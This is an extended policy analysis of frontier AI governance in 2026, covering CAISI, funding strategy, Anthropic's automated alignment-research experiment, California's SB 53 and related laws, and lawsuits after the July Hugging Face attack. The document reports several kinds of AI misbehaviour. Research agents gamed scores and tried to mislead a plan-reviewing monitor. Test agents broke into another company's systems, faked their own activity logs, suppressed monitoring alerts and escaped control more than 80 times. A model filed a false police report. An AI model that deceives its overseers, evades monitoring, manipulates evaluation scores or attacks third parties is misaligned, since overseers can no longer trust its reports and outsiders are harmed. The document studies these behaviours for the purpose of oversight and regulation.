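IFP thinks CAISI's autonomy matters more than its size, and events in 2026 support this. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, MeriTalk reported. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. At the end of that month, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter urging the White House to let the research appear. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head and was not publishing anything, according to Associated Press.

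It is less clear whether the staff could work at all. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June that the centre's staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model, and could not even communicate with other agencies. Two sources told Transformer that the centre was testing models as before. Both accounts are second-hand, and both could be true if the order covered only some of the work or lasted only a few weeks.

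CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but even by Transformer's account, the results apparently had little influence on that decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

But the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, and it appears to achieve more. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. The UK institute has more than three times the staff, so money probably helps a testing office find flaws. Money helps much less if officials ignore the results and the public can't read them.

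Funding also has to be enough to attract staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to hire experts who could earn far more at a company. IFP's figures work out to about $457,000 per employee, including testing costs, which leaves room for better salaries. But a specialist might hesitate to join an office whose last two heads left within months.

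IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, staff stationed inside the companies, and the power to pay for computing time for the companies' alignment teams. The Associated Press reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement offers the access IFP asked for, but not the autonomy. It could give CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money, but critics worry that the White House will alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes.

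### Spending now or holding reserves

Funding also takes time to arrange. The timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation, shows NIST and the administration already working on the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If the AI Futures forecast is right, an official who discovers a new need in 2026 and waits for the ordinary budget may therefore get the money after AI has taken over AI research.

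Philanthropic funders can move faster, and they can also choose to wait. Buying computing power can take weeks, while training a new researcher takes years. The earlier lead-time calculation included forecasts of a 70% and a 12% chance of transformative AI within five years. If training takes three years, a new researcher has a 49% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives on the first forecast and a 93% chance on the second. Computing power that arrives within a month has at least a 98% chance of being in time on both.

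The argument for holding reserves is that a funder will know more later. Today it has to guess which failures will matter, but in a year it might know that a particular model is deceiving its developers in a particular way. A reserve also keeps the funder's options open, and the funder can easily spend it on computing power at short notice.

The argument for spending now rather than waiting for a clear warning is that the warning may never come, or may come when there is nobody left to hire. AI companies will also want as much computing power as they can get at that point, so prices could rise sharply. And a funder that has waited for years may find it hard to decide that it is time to spend.

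Suppose a funder has $10 million, and each million spent now does one unit of good. There is a 50% chance of a clear warning with enough time to act. After a warning, each million does three units of good if a trained team is ready to use it, and one unit otherwise. Without a warning, any money held in reserve is still unspent when the danger arrives.

| Plan | Good done after a warning | Good done without one | Average |
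|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all $10 million now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hold all $10 million | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Spend $4 million now, partly to build a team, and hold $6 million | 22 | 4 | 13 |

With these invented numbers, the mixed plan is best because the early spending makes the reserve more useful. It beats spending everything now if the chance of a usable warning is above one in three. People who expect a sudden takeoff should probably put that chance lower and therefore keep less in reserve.

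The result depends heavily on the assumption that a human team is needed. If AI systems could do the team's work, holding everything would do 30 units of good after a warning and 15 on average, which is better than the mixed plan. An experiment published in August 2026 gives some evidence on whether they can.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures in model behavior, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one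 processor. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also forbade the agents to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

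According to Anthropic's summary, the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea.

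Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test an idea and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also says its best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that proposal closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

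Another test was closer to what a frontier company would want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. That figure overstates the gain, because the early version had already had some alignment training and the normal procedure has to address far more than ten failures. The agent also optimised its score on the same audit the researchers used to report the result.

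### Computing power or people

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. These figures leave out the cost of the processors used for training and of building the benchmarks, but computing power already looks like a better purchase than human labor for searching through training methods.

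But the agents relied on earlier work by people. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, though this was a single run. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but all of them had read the same human research.

People also had to decide what to measure. An agent can't improve the score for a failure that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to show up in a test. The title of the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, didn't mention this limit. The later title adds "well-characterized" and drops "reliably".

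Much alignment research has no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents doing such work could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the work, and the company would then wrongly believe its next model was safe. More computing power could make this worse by letting agents produce more research than people can check.

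Agents may also cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

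The experiment therefore weakens the case for training more people to tune models against existing benchmarks, especially for a funder who expects transformative AI soon, but it does little to weaken the case for funding people who can discover new failures, design tests for them and check the agents' work. Some of these people already have the experience, so a grant could move them to this work without years of training.

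The researchers also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The agents could try so many methods only because each trial took half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need three months to run 150 trials.

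## The laws that require these measures, and their record so far

American state laws on frontier AI mainly require a company to publish how it handles dangerous models, and then to do what it has published. They don't set how much it must spend on safety research. California's law, in effect since 1 January 2026, has the longest record.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that only a few models had crossed the threshold when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Better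 training methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing, so starting in 2027 a state department must report each year on whether to change the threshold.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it and update it at least once a year. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists what the framework must describe, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards for such a model, how the company manages internal use, and how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as an AI-assisted weapon or a model that escapes control.

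A developer also has to publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include the results of their tests for catastrophic risk and explain what part outside evaluators played. Companies therefore now have to publish some of what they used to put in model cards voluntarily, although they can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public-records law, according to the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The office gives the governor and legislature only anonymised yearly totals, so outsiders can't tell whether it has received any reports.

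Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they have reasonable cause to think the company is creating a substantial danger. It may not protect an engineer on another team who notices a danger.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, and both probably worry it more than the fine.

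### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check their claims. Since the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives the incident reports.

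The approach also has support from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

So far, California relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, after a delay to let the small auditing industry grow, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. That leaves the state with whistleblowers, confidential risk summaries written by the companies, and the attorney general's power to sue over false statements. Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what large companies already say they do. However, a company that used to risk only embarrassment by breaking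 its framework can now face a fine.

A complaint in February 2026 tested this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had classed as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that its own framework required at that level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. No official finding or penalty had become public by December 2026.

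A company that writes the rule it has to follow has an incentive to make it vague. Breaking a promise to "test every model for ability X before any internal use" could cost the company $1 million, while a promise to "test as appropriate" almost certainly couldn't. SB 53 might therefore make frameworks less precise over time. Researchers could check this by comparing frameworks published before and after January 2026.

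A company can also weaken its framework openly, as Anthropic did with its voluntary pledge to pause. Under SB 53, the company must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Critics can then dispute the justification, but the requirement doesn't stop the change.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act originally differed substantially from SB 53. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 closely aligned the two. Illinois followed with SB 315, which adds mandatory audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws appear coordinated and share definitions and core duties.

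In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* describes the bills he signed that month as the first state framework for independent AI auditing.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign the voluntary Code of Practice has to show in some other way that it complies.

| Law | Card or framework | Security | Vetting | Outside audit | Timing |
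|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework, and a report with each new model | Framework describes the protection of unreleased weights | No background checks, but the framework covers threats from staff | Optional; the company says whether it used outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Optional | In force from January 2027 |
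| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Compulsory | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not their subject | Not their subject | Not their subject | Framework for independent auditors | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework and model reports for the European Commission | Protection of weights | Code calls for background checks on people who can reach unreleased weights | The Act requires none; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |

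Vetting is the least developed of these measures in law. Only the European code calls for background checks, and it is voluntary.

The maximum fines differ much more than the duties do. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, 3% is almost $2 billion. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. As of December 2026, it had held these powers for only four months.

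The European rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. CSIS finds that nearly all of them require some protection of model weights, but that they differ on outside audits. Legislators removed an audit requirement from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. CSIS also finds that the strictest American bills failed and that those that passed resemble what companies were already doing.

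That pattern fits the worry that laws will require no more than companies already do voluntarily. It also fits a simpler explanation, that companies lobby hardest against the duties that would cost them most. Illinois is an exception to both, because its legislature made audits compulsory before the July attack on Hugging Face caused alarm.

### An attack that nobody had to report

In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into another company's systems. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

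Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from one bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

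In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the attack might meet the first two conditions of the fourth category. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, but outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

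The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing, when METR and Redwood Research reported on 26 August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The dispute is now mostly about whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable lawyers could disagree. But a company shouldn't have to settle such a question to know whether to send a short report. Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting is supposed to produce the information needed to answer it.

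Under this definition, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could copy a frontier model without the company having to tell any of the three states. Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt.

A compulsory report might have added little. Existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, and OpenAI published more than that on 21 July, the day after it connected the attack with its own agents. That was within California's 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit, though neither applied to OpenAI in this case.

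A duty to report near misses would have mattered more. OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs in late May. Under a 15-day limit, the company would have had to tell the state by mid-June, about a month before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The Office of Emergency Services might not have understood the warning, but writing the report could have alerted the people at OpenAI who restarted the tests in July.

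OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring during training and testing for model behavior that could breach another company's security. This requirement would have applied to the July tests, which OpenAI ran with its monitors off. The company had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

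Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An annual audit might still have missed a warning that appeared in May, before the attack in July. But an auditor could have asked a few months earlier why nobody was monitoring agents during dangerous tests.

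### The case against disclosure

Critics say that disclosure without verification can't prevent a catastrophe. A company can accurately describe inadequate precautions, and the law still lets it go ahead. The first compulsory report might not arrive until after 50 people have died. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, made a similar point to Mission Local, comparing AI with national security, where officials plan their response before an attack.

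Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. They also want California to build up independent testing, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They argue that without disclosure, legislators would know much less about the dangers when writing those later rules.

The events of 2026 give this reply some support. Within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, California had its two new laws on auditors. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November the state recommended legislation on safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency responses.

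But little of the public evidence behind these steps came from SB 53. Most came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. The state's confidential files may contain more. But the law doesn't yet seem to be informing the people it is supposed to inform, since Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

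A different objection, made in *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, is that audits and a general duty of care would do nothing about the engineering failure behind the attack, an insecure test environment, and would impose costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. The first point is fair for most of the proposals, though not for OpenAI's own request for compulsory monitoring. The second is weaker for SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

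### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. On 16 November he sued, almost four months after OpenAI admitted its role.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes California's two claims against OpenAI. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim is directly under SB 53, though an unfair-competition case can include breaches of other laws. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of letting agents into other organisations' systems.

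The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each case counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count many more violations. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would be more serious for the company.

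OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the case was filed.

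Other companies could conclude from the suit that it is safer to investigate and publish less, because part of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements, including the count of 80 cases and an October report that agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Compulsory reporting would reduce that problem, because companies would also face a penalty for staying silent. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems don't suffer for finding them.

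Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups cite the July attack and later incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). SB 53 doesn't let private parties sue over a company's failure to publish or report, which helps explain why the groups also sued under the older Unfair Competition Law.

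General laws are already in force and can cover conduct that SB 53 misses. But a judge has to decide what they require of an AI company, which happens only after the event and probably takes several years. Neither suit is likely to establish before 2028 what counts as a safe test environment.

### From bill to audit

SB 53 could take effect three months after Newsom signed it because companies already had most of the documents it requires. That is soon enough to be useful under almost any forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The duties in New York's RAISE Act begin about a year after the governor signed it. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models until more than two years after the act was adopted in 2024.

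Audits take the longest to introduce. California's legislature was considering them in SB 1047 in early 2024, and the first audits required by any state are due in Illinois in 2028. We can put these periods into the earlier lead-time calculation, which uses forecasts of a 70% and a 12% chance of transformative AI within five years.

| Audit requirement | In time, first forecaster | In time, second forecaster |
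|---|---|---|
| Illinois, if audits start in January 2028 | 77% | 97% |
| A new bill that takes four years to produce its first audit | 38% | 90% |

For someone with short timelines, the Illinois law is therefore worth much more than a better audit law that a legislature hasn't started on. But AI Futures expects AI to surpass human researchers during 2027, and on that forecast even Illinois's auditors would start work after AI had taken over the research.

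The legislators who wrote the three state laws seem to share this concern. In September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, asked companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outsiders verifying it. They said in a statement, reported in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They didn't want the pact to replace legislation. Embedded assessors, whom companies can admit within weeks, could do some of the checking in the meantime.

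### Faster action from the White House

The federal government has moved faster than the legislatures but has published much less about how it makes decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. In June, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their models before release.

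Critics call this licensing without published criteria, though participation is formally voluntary. But the government showed in June, with its export-control letter to Anthropic, that it can force a model offline. A company might reasonably decide that refusing is too risky, even though no published standard sets out what its model has to pass. The best test of whether companies can refuse would be for one to decline and release its model anyway.

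Secrecy is partly justified, because publishing the exact tests could help a company train its model to pass them. But the government could still publish what kinds of danger it looks for, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

The companies conceded even less in the White House accord of 29 September. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits them voluntarily to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies appointed auditors within a few months,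 the accord would produce audits sooner than the Illinois law. But nobody can fine a company for ignoring the accord, and a company could choose a lenient auditor.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that legislatures could gain some of this speed by passing a law that gives an agency narrow power to change which incidents companies must report, and to investigate serious ones. After the July attack, such an agency could have proposed adding break-ins at other organisations to the list and asked for public comment, without waiting for the next legislative session. Companies and the public could still have read the new rule and challenged it in court.

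## How the measures fit into the wider case for regulation

People who want governments to have such powers over frontier AI usually want more than model cards and background checks. Some would add resident inspectors, and others would ban superintelligence altogether. How important the four measures look depends on which of these policies you think is right.

### Why regulate at all

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's July tests, but it had to deal with the break-in. When outsiders bear most of the cost of an accident, the company running the risk has too little reason to prevent it. For example, a safeguard might cost $20 million and make a serious break-in ten percentage points less likely. If the break-in would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $1 billion, the safeguard would save outsiders $100 million on average but the company only $5 million, so the company wouldn't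 buy it.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would make the company pay for all the harm. American courts usually ask whether a defendant took reasonable care. But for activities such as dynamite blasting, they apply strict liability, which makes defendants pay however careful they were. Porcaro thinks advanced AI belongs in the same category. The company in the example would then buy the safeguard. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and compensation is little use to people who have died. The case for rules that apply beforehand therefore gets stronger as the possible harm grows.

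Competition is another reason to regulate, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as IFP quotes it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If each company would slow down only when the others do, a rule that binds them all could bring about the slower development their leaders say they want.

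President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. AI leaders may be doing so because they expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more, or because they are frightened. Signing a letter or publishing an essay requires little sacrifice, so either is weak evidence of which explanation is right.

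The companies also know far more than anyone else about what their models can do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are keeping their own safety commitments (ARI, 2026). This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure even if you doubt that AI is very dangerous, because disclosure is how you would find out. But disclosure doesn't make a company pay for the harm it causes or stop a rival from skimping on safety.

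### The case against

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and normally prefers to rely on existing laws for each industry. He objects that nobody has defined the recursive self-improvement that some bills would ban. It isn't clear, for example, whether a coding agent that improves a company's training software would count. But he considers security for training the least controversial of the proposals and supports incident reports and access for independent evaluators. A sceptic about regulation can therefore accept much of what the four measures involve.

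A related objection is that it is too early to write good rules. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and scientific progress to become safe. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Wiblin in December 2025 that a democratic government is more or less meant to react to events. Waiting makes sense when people can survive the first accidents and learn from them. Semafor's writer concedes that if AI could permanently escape human control, it would be the first technology we can't safely learn about through accidents.

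Regulation can also entrench large firms. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue spends about 0.015% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million spends 2%. SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its heavier duties, but such an exemption has to end before a small company builds something dangerous.

The best evidence for a third worry, that politicians will abuse their control, comes from June 2026, when the government restricted new models without published criteria. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments should review powerful models before release, but objects to leaving the review to White House discretion. She favors an approach like the old export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key length that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods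 secret. The worry about abuse therefore counts against discretion more than against regulation. The White House acted without any new law from Congress, and a clear statute might have limited its discretion.

### Private verification

Some people think regulation should consist mostly of these measures. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* proposed in April 2026 that the federal government adopt the transparency rules of California and New York nationwide and pay CAISI and other agencies to test models for dangers to national security. A network of private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would inspect the largest developers to check whether their safeguards match their claims.

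He rejects licensing because no single body could understand every risk of such a general technology, and because both the industry and its opponents would pressure whoever issued the licences. He also opposes nationalisation, because up to half of the research staff at frontier companies are foreign nationals, and a government project might not be able to employ them.

By June, Ball was working at OpenAI, and he began an essay in Hyperdimensional by saying that it didn't represent the company's views. He argued that limiting the best models to a few approved organisations is dangerous in itself, since most of those organisations would already be powerful. Companies also earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. OpenAI would profit from the light rules he favours, which is a reason to look for other support for his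 argument, but he had already proposed private verification in April, when he was a fellow at a think tank.

The main difficulty is who pays the verifiers. Lorica points out that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top grades. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. Under an August blueprint from ARI (2026), government examiners would do the checking first, and private verifiers would come in only once there is a market strong enough to resist capture by the companies.

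The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, is meant to combine the two. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a new official at the Commerce Department would license verifiers, and each very large developer would have to retain one. The department could keep companies from picking lenient verifiers by assigning the verifiers itself, as long as there were enough of them.

Verification could begin through contracts before Congress acts. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of doing business with an AI company. The paper acknowledges that contracts are weakest when they matter most, because a company told to stop years of work can withdraw or move the work abroad. It proposes using contracts to build expertise while legislators write the law.

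Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the body's tests before companies could sell them in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Amodei prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's tests would come too late for a model that a company has already used for months in its own research.

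If timelines are short, the main advantage of private verification is that some of the verifiers already exist. But verifiers can only report what they find. Ball's April proposal gives nobody a new power to stop a project when those findings are alarming.

### Low-regret policies and a threshold for slowing down

IFP, the think tank that wants a larger budget for CAISI, treats the measures as preparation. It isn't sure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, so it looks for "low-regret" policies, which cost little if the danger turns out to be small. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give five tests for such a policy:

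- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible.
- It is cheap, or useful anyway, if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

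Protecting model weights passes the third test easily, because companies already face spies and thieves. It passes the fourth only if every leading company has to do it, since a company that was alone in paying for the highest level of security could fall behind. Compulsory reports on how companies manage risk do well on all five tests. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish the science behind their progress, but would not force them to. A vetting rule based on each job's risk could pass, but a ban on foreign staff would probably fail the second test because it would take people away from ordinary products.

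The tests favour modest steps by design. An order to stop training for six months fails the third test because it would be very costly if the danger were imaginary, even if it would prevent a disaster were the danger real. This preference for modest steps is reasonable for someone who considers automated AI research a distant possibility, but someone who expects it in 2027 should care less about avoiding regret if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

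IFP proposes agreeing in advance on thresholds for automated AI research, with experts specifying which kinds are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research. It could use them instead to serve customers, build new applications, make AI safer or make society more resilient. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

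IFP doesn't say where the thresholds should be. It hopes that choosing them will help people who disagree about the future compromise, since someone who thinks AI will never speed up research tenfold loses nothing by agreeing to rules for that case. But someone has to measure the speed-up, and METR's estimate after eleven weeks at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. A threshold of twice the earlier pace would fall within that range, so the company could plausibly deny having crossed it. Thresholds therefore depend on better disclosure and on assessors with access to internal records.

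OpenAI endorses a similar order of steps in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*: transparency and independent assessment first, then defence against cyberattacks, then pacing, on which it promises proposals soon. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI blueprint for relying on tests, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors that don't yet exist, and said they would take years to build. If pacing has to wait until all the groundwork is finished, it may come after AI has already taken over AI research.

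### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, makes the measures part of a compulsory system. It compares AI with nuclear materials, dangerous germs and weapons, for which the American government decides how hazardous each item is and what protection it needs.

The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to models and buildings, as Pentagon staff do in weapons makers' factories. They would review safeguards while a company was still building a model, so they could notice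 a dangerous one even if it was never released.

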